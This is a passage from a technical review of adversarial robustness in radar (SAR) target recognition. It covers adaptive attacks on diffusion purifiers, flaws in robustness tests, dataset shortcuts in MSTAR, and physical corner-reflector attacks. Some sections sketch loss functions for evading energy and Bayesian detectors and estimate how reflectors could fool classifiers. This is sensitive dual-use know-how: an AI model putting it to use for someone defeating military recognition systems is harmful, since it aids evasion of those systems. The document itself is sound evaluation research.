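∇ₓ E[L(F(T(x)), y)] ≈ (1/H) Σₕ ∇ₓ L(F(Tₕ(x)), y),

where T₁ to T_H are separate runs of the defense. With H = 20, the sign in the example above is right 81% of the time, and the one-step attack does about 63% of the possible damage. More runs help further, but each one adds to the cost.

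Averaging over runs can fail when they require opposite changes. If half need a brighter pixel and half a darker one, the average change is near zero and helps against neither. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem of this kind in attacks on diffusion purifiers and proposes concentrating the attack on the purification runs that are easiest to defeat.

Gradient-free attacks can still work when a defense breaks the gradient. They change the image, observe the output and keep the changes that help, which takes many more tries than a gradient attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines three gradient-based attacks with one random search and sets the step sizes automatically. It is a good routine check on a network with ordinary gradients, including an adversarially trained one, but it is less reliable on a defense with many random steps.

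Accuracy with simple preprocessing can fall sharply under an adaptive attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested software agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know the preprocessing and 8.3% under an adaptive attack. With added Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages. Some of the drop comes from extra attempts, because the adaptive score counts the worst of three attacks on each page.

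### Signs of a flawed test

Results that break any of the following patterns are a reason to doubt the attack before crediting the defense. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack with the same budget and access. A white-box attack should beat a black-box one, and a larger budget should lower accuracy. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero or close to it, since the attacker could turn every chip into the same gray square.

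*SRAW-Attack* reports that one-step FGSM succeeded more often than PGD on three of eight undefended networks. On ConvNeXt, for example, FGSM succeeded on 65.43% of chips and PGD on 60.27%. This suggests that the PGD settings were poorly tuned, which may explain part of the lead that other attacks have over PGD in the same table.

The semantic smoothing results call for caution for a different reason. With ten views, Brignac and colleagues measured accuracy under FGSM within about a point of the clean figure at all three budgets, from 0.001 to 0.005. So small an effect would be expected if the attack never reached the part of the system that now determines the answer. The generator may be hard to attack, but this test can't show that it is.

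*NADD* (2026) reports that GDMP, a diffusion purifier, was tested against an attacker without access to the diffusion model's gradients, and calls this unrealistic for a white-box attack. It also reports that another method in this area used different diffusion models for the attack and the defense.

### The record in computer vision

Researchers have repeatedly defeated defenses that did well in their original tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined by writing new loss functions that included the detector. The hardest detector to beat measured disagreement between randomized copies of a network, much like the Bayesian detector for SAR. It forced the attacker to use larger perturbations.

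*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven relied on hidden or broken gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defenses that held up.

By 2020, many designers were testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses whose original papers had attempted such tests. A designer's own adaptive attack is therefore weaker evidence than a serious attempt by someone who wants to break the defense.

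None of these studies used radar images. Their results are a reason to doubt an untested SAR defense, but they don't show how any particular one would perform.

### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

The best-documented case is DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' diffusion purifier. In its original test on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 70.64% accuracy under an attack that used approximate gradients. Exact gradients are hard to compute because the usual method stores the results of every purification step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

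*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found PGD more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion-based purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) combined PGD with exact gradients and averaging over many runs. It measured 45.83% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure, compared with 71.29% in the original report and 51.13% under the 2023 method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients and averaging, and found both DiffPure and GDMP weaker than their designers had claimed.

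The most detailed re-evaluation is by Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They solved the memory problem with gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forward and save the intermediate images and the random noise outside the graphics card's memory.
2. Start from the final image and recompute one purification step at a time from its saved input.
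3. Compute the gradient of that step, multiply it into the running total by the chain rule and move to the step before.

This takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but memory use stays constant. On one purifier with 1,500 steps, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps, even for a single small image.

The table shows accuracy in percent on 510 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For the last two columns, Du and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 runs and classified each attacked image by its average output over 50 purifications. The energy-based purifier removes perturbations by moving an image toward lower energy in many small, noisy steps.

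| Purifier | Clean images | Earlier published result | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 93.33 | 70.64 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79 | 54.69 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based | 84.51 | 54.90 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

DiffPure appeared twice as robust under BPDA, which approximates gradients, as it did under an attack using exact gradients. The energy-based purifier lost nearly all its apparent robustness under exact gradients, though Du and colleagues had to retrain it with smooth activation functions to compute them. BPDA gave similar results on the original and retrained versions, so the retraining probably doesn't explain the loss. On 100 larger photographs from ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier was 22% accurate against perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 40.93% in the original DiffPure paper.

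Diffusion purification still helps against such an attack, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42% when an undefended network would get almost no images right. But that is far less than the 71% that first made the method look attractive.

When Du and colleagues trained the discrete diffusion model on a food dataset instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 35.48% to 7.65%. With CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy was 37.89%. A SAR purifier trained on unlabeled ship chips from other radars might therefore protect a tank classifier poorly.

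AutoAttack remains common in this literature despite its problems with diffusion-based purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of these purifiers because of hidden gradients, and therefore runs it with full gradients.

### How to count success against a random defense

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack when the defense classifies the same image differently from one run to the next. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported cutting DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, evaluated the resulting images over 50 purifications and measured 61.57% accuracy. They argue that stopping at the first failed purification overstates the attack's success, because the next one might have given the right answer.

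Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that testing only one random purification makes the defense look too strong, because an attacker can resubmit an image until one attempt succeeds. If a purifier gives the right answer on 80% of its runs, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. A majority vote over many runs would almost always be right.

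The better measure depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter needs to succeed only once, but one hiding a tank may need to fool the radar on every pass, so occasional wrong answers help that attacker much less. Voting across purifications also makes the defender's result more stable. When Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification, but only from 55% to 58% with fifty.

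Adding randomness can improve the defense, weaken the attack, or both. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) raised the share of fresh noise at each denoising step from 0 to 1 and found that accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily. They attribute this to greater robustness, since the purifier's path becomes harder to predict. However, more noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate. Separating the two effects would require increasing the number of runs that EOT averages until accuracy stopped falling.

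The form of the perturbation matters too. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes broad, low-frequency changes and limits their visibility with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a standard pixel budget. In tests for *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both a one-step denoiser and DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. TARO's own purifier did much better. The 0.0% isn't comparable with the 42% at 8/255, because the attacker faced a different limit. But the result resembles Peng and colleagues' filter test, where the broad patches of the speckle-variant attack survived both filters, so a low-frequency attack is an obvious one to try on a SAR purifier.

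### What attackers knew in tests of SAR defenses

The table covers SAR defenses with published attack results. The last column indicates whether the attack took the complete defense into account.

| Defense | What the attack targeted | Attacks and budgets | Complete defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training for small hardware (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | Trained network | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Yes |
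| PGD training with a small budget (Tianrui Chen and colleagues) | Trained network | PGD, 50 steps, from 1/255; four other pixel attacks | Yes |
| Training on reflectors (Peng and colleagues) | Trained network | One to three SMGAA reflectors; PGD, 4/255 | Yes |
| Training on perturbed signals (Goodwin and colleagues) | Trained network | DeepFool, smallest successful change | Yes |
| UACL (Xu and colleagues) | Undefended network | PGD, 8/255 and 16/255; others | No |
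| Gaussian and median filters (Peng and colleagues) | Unfiltered network | Small and sparse pixel changes; one to three reflectors | No |
| Semantic smoothing (Brignac and colleagues) | Classifier without the view generator | FGSM and PGD, 0.001 to 0.005; one to three reflectors | No |
| Entropy-weighted ensemble (Oveis and colleagues) | A fifth network outside the ensemble | FGSM, several budgets | No |
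| Energy detector | Classifier's answer | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in limited regions | No |
| Bayesian detector (Ye and colleagues) | Classifier's answer | One to three OTSA reflectors | No |

The four defenses with a "yes" all use adversarial training. They are easy to test adaptively because the trained network is the whole defense, but PGD alone can still miss weaknesses. Wickramasinghe and colleagues convert their networks to 8-bit integers, which could break the gradients PGD uses. Broken gradients would tend to raise measured robustness, but it fell slightly after compression, so there is no obvious sign of this problem.

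SGCIF-VAE, the purifier guided by scattering centers, isn't in the table because its abstract doesn't name the attacks used to test it, and PIHA is missing because its published tests include no attacks. An adaptive test of SGCIF-VAE should average gradients over the purifier's random draws.

No paper in the table reports an attack on another group's finished SAR defense. The papers in the last six rows report no adaptive test, so the effect of an attacker who knows the defense is unknown. Any of these defenses might keep much of its measured accuracy, as the filter did in the linear example.

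### Adaptive attacks that researchers could try

An adaptive attack on the energy detector would need only a small change to the usual loss. At temperature 1, the classification loss that PGD tries to raise is

L = −f_y(x) + log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x) = −f_y(x) − E(x).

An attack that raises this loss must lower the true class's score, the energy, or both. The detector classifies low-energy chips as ordinary, so a standard attack already moves the chip partly toward evading detection. This may explain why the detector performed poorly against BIM, which repeats that step many times.

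A clean chip that scores 10 for its true class and 0 for the other nine has an energy of about −10. An attack that lowers the true score to 1 and raises one wrong score to 2 changes the answer but raises the energy to about −2.9, which would probably trigger an alarm. An attack that instead lowers the true score to 0 and raises the wrong one to 10 leaves the energy unchanged. An adaptive attacker would do this by giving the energy more weight in the loss. The detector's second version, which trains the network to give attacked chips high energy, may make this harder.

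For the Bayesian detector, the attacker could choose the reflector parameters Θ to maximize

(1/N) Σₖ L(Fₖ(x + r(Θ)), y) − λ · I(x + r(Θ)),

where Fₖ is the network with the k-th draw of weights, r(Θ) is what the reflectors add to the image, I is the alarm score, and λ sets the importance of staying undetected. Making every draw agree on the same wrong class would satisfy both terms, since the alarm score measures disagreement. But three reflectors have only 21 parameters, compared with 7,744 pixels, so the attacker has much less freedom than in Carlini and Wagner's tests. A physical reflector may be unable to fool the classifier and avoid detection together, particularly if it must also work from several directions.

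Semantic smoothing takes more computation to attack. To compute a full gradient, an attacker would have to backpropagate from the classifier through every denoising step to the feature grid and the original chip, and average the result over random viewing angles. An attacker could reduce the computation by bypassing the diffusion model and targeting only the grid, looking for a perturbation that makes a T-72's grid resemble a T-62's. Brignac and colleagues leave the question of how perturbations spread through the generator to future work.

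### New attacks on defended SAR networks

*SRAW-Attack* (January 2026) warps the chip by moving nine control points in a 3 by 3 grid over it. The central point, on the vehicle, can move only slightly, while the eight in the background can move further. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to these movements, averaged over several warps to reduce noise.

Its tests split the MSTAR chips randomly into training and test sets at a ratio of three to one, which is easier than the usual split by angle. The mean attack success rate on eight undefended networks was 78.62%. The table shows attack success rates in percent for ResNet with no defense and with each of three defenses. DeCoWa is an older attack that uses warping to help find a pixel perturbation.

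| Attack | No defense | PGD training | Randomized smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.51 | 45.73 | 63.99 | 61.38 |
| PGD | 79.13 | 48.33 | 77.04 | 46.24 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.69 | 48.85 | 65.03 | 42.59 |
| DeCoWa | 76.51 | 43.64 | 77.04 | 73.91 |
| SRAW | 81.73 | 62.95 | 79.65 | 78.60 |

Adversarial training helped against every attack, but least against the warp. Training on small pixel changes doesn't prepare a network for a vehicle whose surroundings have shifted. JPEG compression cut PGD's success by 33 percentage points but SRAW's by only 3, probably because compression discards fine detail and a smooth warp adds little.

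Randomized smoothing did almost nothing. Three of the nine attacks in the full comparison were slightly more successful with smoothing than without it, although *SRAW-Attack* says that the defenses reduced the effectiveness of all attacks. The paper gives neither the noise level nor the pixel attacks' numerical budget. It also doesn't say whether the network was trained on noisy images, and smoothing needs that training to work well.

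SRAW is a new attack, but the paper does not show that it is adaptive. It doesn't report whether the attack computed its warps through the smoothing vote or the JPEG step, or on the adversarially trained network. If the warps came from the undefended ResNet, an attack computed against the complete defense could do more damage. The warp is also hard to produce outside a computer, though the paper suggests that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes to the radar, might do it.

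Su, Quan and colleagues describe the other recent attack on defended models in *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, published online in the *Journal of Radars* in late 2025. They combine several image transformations with gradients from a group of substitute networks, then search for the best balance between fooling the classifier and keeping the change hard to see. At a perturbation factor of 0.031, about 8/255, the target model's accuracy falls to 28.81%. Su and colleagues say the attack stays effective against six defense strategies.

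The results table labels those strategies FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PGD and VT, all names of attacks. The labels may refer to networks trained on images from each attack. But the perturbation size also changes from row to row, and accuracy closely tracks it, falling from 28.81% at 0.0310 in the VT row to 19.90% at 0.0369 in the FGSM row. The VT row repeats the paper's main result exactly. The rows therefore seem to give the best balance found in each setting, and they can't show which defense would do better against the same perturbation.

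Judging by the published evidence, this attack isn't adaptive either. Su and colleagues split MSTAR into separate halves for the attacker and the target, and built the perturbations on substitute networks. They therefore mainly tested how well an attack transfers to a network the attacker hasn't seen.

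## What results on public datasets show about radar in use

Most of the results described so far come from MSTAR, a set of image chips that one radar recorded in the 1990s, and researchers disagree about what these results show about radar in use. Lemeire and colleagues chose MSTAR because, unlike the other public datasets they considered, it shows each vehicle from closely spaced directions all the way around. Comparing a network with and without a defense on the same chips can also show whether the defense has any effect.

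Critics doubt that the effect carries over to other places and radars. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists two major deficiencies of MSTAR. The backgrounds of the training and test images are correlated, and the test images are public, so designers can tune their methods to them. The survey proposes a benchmark with secret test labels. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), Peng, Peng and colleagues object that the simulated attacker usually has the target network or its training data. They say this can make the research "insignificant or misleading" when the real model and data are well protected.

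### Why published scores cannot be ranked

In PGD tests on MSTAR, semantic smoothing with ten views reached 94% accuracy with changes of up to 0.005 per pixel, while the adversarially trained Two-Stream network reached 84% with changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), roughly six times as large. The attack on the Two-Stream network also took the complete defense into account, and the attack on semantic smoothing did not. The table shows how much test conditions vary.

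| Work | Largest change per pixel | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Brignac and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.005 | About 500 sampled MSTAR chips |
| SMGAA paper (2022) | 4/255 (0.016) in the PGD training test | 1,000 MSTAR chips that eight networks had all classified correctly |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | 8/255 (0.031) | MSTAR; the scores fit the standard 2,425 chips |
| *SRAW-Attack* | Not stated | A random quarter of MSTAR |
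| Lemeire and colleagues | No pixel limit; one to eight reflectors | MSTAR chips from four depression angles, some of them used to train the classifier |
| Peng and colleagues (2024) | 16/255 (0.063) | 1,345 measured chips from the SAMPLE dataset, all used to train the target networks |

*SRAW-Attack* does not report its perturbation budget, ε, but its image quality figures allow an estimate. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so its peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.24 decibels implies an ε of about 7/255. The true value is probably a little higher, because black pixels can't get darker. The same calculation gives a typical change of nearly 12/255 for DeCoWa, so the attacks differed in size even within this one comparison.

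The same perturbation budget can also allow different changes in brightness, because researchers process the chips differently. Suppose one group uses a linear brightness scale and another uses a logarithmic scale covering 40 decibels. With a budget of 8/255 on the linear scale, an attacker can brighten grass of brightness 0.1 by 31% and a scattering center of brightness 0.8 by 4%. On the logarithmic scale, the attacker can brighten both by about 16%.

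Vulnerability also depends on the network's architecture. The small-budget PGD attack that fooled A-ConvNet on 2.3% of chips fooled MobileNetV2 on all of them. Part of the gap may come from MobileNetV2's enlarged input, which contains no more radar information but lets an attacker add detail finer than the radar resolved.

Random splits make a test easier because chips of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly identical. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, avoids making new random splits for this reason. MSTAR has up to about 300 chips per vehicle at each of the two standard depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down), so neighbors are often little more than a degree apart. If a random split puts three quarters of the chips in the training set, about 94% of test chips have at least one of their two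 nearest neighbors there. The standard split is only somewhat safer, because its training set contains similar views taken 2 degrees steeper.

Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare the fooling rates of their physical attacks with earlier ones, because each group models and limits its reflectors differently and an unrealistic reflector can easily achieve a high rate.

### What the grass gives away

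According to Lemeire and colleagues, all MSTAR chips of a given class show the same physical scene from different angles. If the T-72 stood on taller or wetter grass than the T-62, a network could use this background correlation to tell the two tanks apart. The shortcut would also work on the test chips, which show the same ground.

Shaya tested how well a network can identify targets from the surrounding ground alone by training ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on MSTAR chips with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero. Only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide remained, but the network still classified 73.3% of test chips correctly, compared with 99.1% for whole chips and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.9%, when only the central 64 by 64 pixels were set to zero, so the information is spread throughout the ground. Cropping the chip, as A-ConvNet does, is therefore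 unlikely to stop a network from using the ground.

However, these networks were trained only on the ground, so the result shows that the ground contains class information, but not how much a network trained on whole chips uses it. Shaya cites an earlier, more direct experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test chips of an already trained classifier. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%. Some of both drops may come from the blank areas, which the classifier had not seen in training.

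Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the network's score among three regions: target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), which is the surrounding ground. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let v be the score for the true class when only the listed regions keep their pixels and noise replaces the rest. The clutter's contribution is

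⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to a set of regions, and the fractions average these gains over every order in which the three regions could be added. The table shows each region's share in percent for four of the eight networks tested.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27 | 53 | 20 |
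| A-ConvNet | 36 | 45 | 20 |
| ResNet50 | 38 | 36 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50 | 27 | 23 |

One cue is the target-to-clutter brightness ratio, which differs between classes in much the same way in the training and test sets. When Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the clutter to remove this cue, the networks relied less on the clutter. But the larger networks still used it, apparently because they had learned its texture.

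### Negative robustness

A network that relies on the ground around a vehicle can seem harder to fool than it is, which is the negative robustness mentioned earlier. Suppose the right class leads by 3 points, with 1.5 from the vehicle and 1.5 from the grass. Reflectors on the vehicle that reduce the lead by 2 points leave the right class ahead by 1, so the attack fails. On a different field, where the grass adds nothing to the lead, the right class leads by only 1.5 and the same reflectors succeed.

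The evidence for this in SAR is indirect so far. *SRAW-Attack*, which introduced the term, relies on Grad-CAM maps and does not test what happens when the background changes. In that paper's tests, PGD fooled ConvNeXt least often, and a ConvNeXt also had the largest clutter share in Li and colleagues' study. That may be a coincidence, because PGD can change the grass too, so relying on the grass should give no protection against it. Testing the claim requires an attack confined to the vehicle.

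Target masks make such a test possible. SARBake is a public set of masks that label the target, shadow and clutter pixels in MSTAR chips. A researcher could use it as follows:

1. Attack the chips with reflectors on the vehicle and measure how far accuracy falls.
2. In both the clean and the attacked chips, replace the clutter with clutter from a chip of another class.
3. Measure the fall in accuracy again on the altered chips.

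If the reflectors cause many more errors after the clutter is swapped, the original clutter was protecting the network. The comparison needs the clean chips because swapping the clutter causes errors by itself. In a study by Geng and colleagues that Shaya cites, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when the test clutter changed.

The SARBake masks have flaws that could affect the result. They come from 3D models of the vehicles, and Li and colleagues warn that some do not match the actual image. Vehicle pixels outside the mask would disappear in the swap, and a reflector's response can extend past the mask's edge. A tight outline also reveals the vehicle's shape, which is a problem if a network trains on the clutter alone. Shaya avoided this by using a square of the same size for every chip.

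None of the defense papers discussed here reports such a test. Adversarially trained networks might do well on one, since their relevance maps shifted from the background to the vehicle. But *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* left adversarial tests of its networks, which ignore clutter, to later work.

### New scenes and new angles

Shaya also tested networks on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types that a radar imaged in five scenes and at four depression angles. A network trained on the two simplest scenes reached 96.8% on held-out chips from those scenes, but only 22.8% in the three cluttered scenes. Removing everything but a square around the vehicle in both training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so learning the old background had reduced accuracy there. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images,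 reached 16.8% on full chips.

No one attacked these networks. An attacker has little to gain against a classifier that is right on 23% of chips in a new scene. The fooling rate does not reflect this because it counts only the chips that the classifier got right before the attack. Defending such a classifier against reflectors would achieve little until its accuracy on ordinary images improved.

Accuracy also fell as the difference in depression angle between training and test images grew. With 230 training chips per class, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The standard MSTAR test has a difference of 2 degrees.

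Accuracy on vehicle types without training images at the test angle was even lower when other types had them. At a gap of 45 degrees, it was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had them. The network assigned 89.5% of the chips from the untrained types to types it had been trained on at that angle. Shaya calls these confident errors, but the experiment recorded only the predicted labels, not the network's confidence.

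A radar operator knows the depression angle, so Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst when its angle is far from the nearest training angle for any candidate type. This rule doesn't require a better network. It would catch some ordinary errors, but not a reflector attack at a familiar angle.

### From a simulated reflector to a real one

Lemeire and colleagues fooled the classifier 99.2% of the time when the attacker knew the radar's direction, as most earlier studies assume, but they measured this on the same images they had used to place the reflector. When the attacker's estimate of the angle could be off by up to 45 degrees, a single reflector succeeded 47.3% of the time. Four reflectors designed for any direction succeeded 69.1% of the time. Published rates for a known angle therefore probably overstate what an opponent with a few reflectors could achieve.

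The simulation also leaves out several effects of a real vehicle and a real flight:

- **Hidden reflectors.** The simulation does not model a turret or hull blocking the radar's view of a reflector, so reflectors may be visible from fewer directions than it assumes.
- **Extra bounces.** Waves can bounce between a reflector and the vehicle before they return to the radar. The simulation simply adds the two separate responses.
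- **Placement errors.** It assumes exact positions and orientations. Some positions may also be unusable because a reflector would block a sensor or a moving part.
- **Flight and surface errors.** An aircraft strays from its planned path, and real metal plates are not perfectly smooth.

The reflectors' brightness is also uncertain because MSTAR images have no absolute scale. Lemeire and colleagues assumed that a 30-centimeter reflector's peak would be half as bright as the vehicles' strongest returns, averaged over the classes. If that estimate is too high or too low, an attacker can compensate by changing the reflector's size. The strength of the echo grows with the square of the edge length, so a reflector with 42-centimeter edges returns about twice as much as one with 30-centimeter edges.

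Processing can reduce the brightness of a very bright reflector in the image. Shaya's software clips the brightest 1% of pixels in each chip, or about 164 pixels in a 128 by 128 chip. Three reflectors cover fewer pixels than that, so much of their extra brightness could be lost. MSTAR's chips are already centered, but a system in use has to find and crop the vehicle from a larger scene, and a bright reflector might shift the crop.

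### From synthetic to measured images

An opponent may not have a military radar's images, but can simulate images of their own vehicles. Peng and colleagues tested such an attack on SAMPLE, a US Air Force dataset that pairs each of 1,345 measured chips with a synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same angle. They trained substitute networks on the synthetic images, computed perturbations on those images and added the perturbations to the measured chips. They then used the altered chips to attack eleven networks trained on measured data.

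PGD perturbations computed on a substitute ResNet-18 trained on measured chips fooled the target models 51.9% of the time on average. When the substitute was trained only on synthetic data, the rate fell to 25.0%. Peng and colleagues raised it to 47.4% by adjusting the substitute so that its gradients changed less when they added noise to an image. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) reports further gains from a related method.

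The substitute's attacks could succeed even when it recognized real vehicles poorly. Training with added noise raised its accuracy on measured chips from 66% to 91% but lowered the attack's success to 17.6%. A version adjusted for attack averaged 45.2% success, with only 46.8% accuracy on measured chips. A simulator may therefore be good enough for an attacker even if it is too poor for training a classifier.

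Simulated reflectors transferred less well. Three reflectors computed on synthetic images fooled four target networks on an average of 26% of 100 measured chips, and on 35% with the improved substitute. These reflectors were also added in software, and the attacker knew the exact viewing angle. The target networks had trained on the test chips, so the rates might differ on new images.

Defenses trained on simulated reflectors could face a similar gap between synthetic and measured data. The unadjusted ResNet-18 correctly classified over 99.9% of synthetic chips but only 66% of measured ones. The gap should be smaller for reflectors, because a corner reflector is much simpler than a tank, and Lemeire and colleagues based their reflector model on a method that agrees closely with measurements. However, the interaction between reflector and vehicle is harder to predict.

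### Evidence from the field

Lemeire and colleagues note that published reflector attacks have only been simulated. The defense papers discussed here report no measured trials either, and none cites an official program that tests fielded recognition systems against such attacks. Unpublished tests may exist, since many operational radar datasets are confidential.

A small first trial could image one vehicle from many directions with four optimized reflectors, with the same reflectors in random positions, and with none. The simulated fooling rates are about 69% for the optimized positions and 7% for the random ones. If the real rates are close to these, 20 images of each arrangement would show a clear difference. Running defended and undefended classifiers on the same images would also show whether a defense works on real reflectors.
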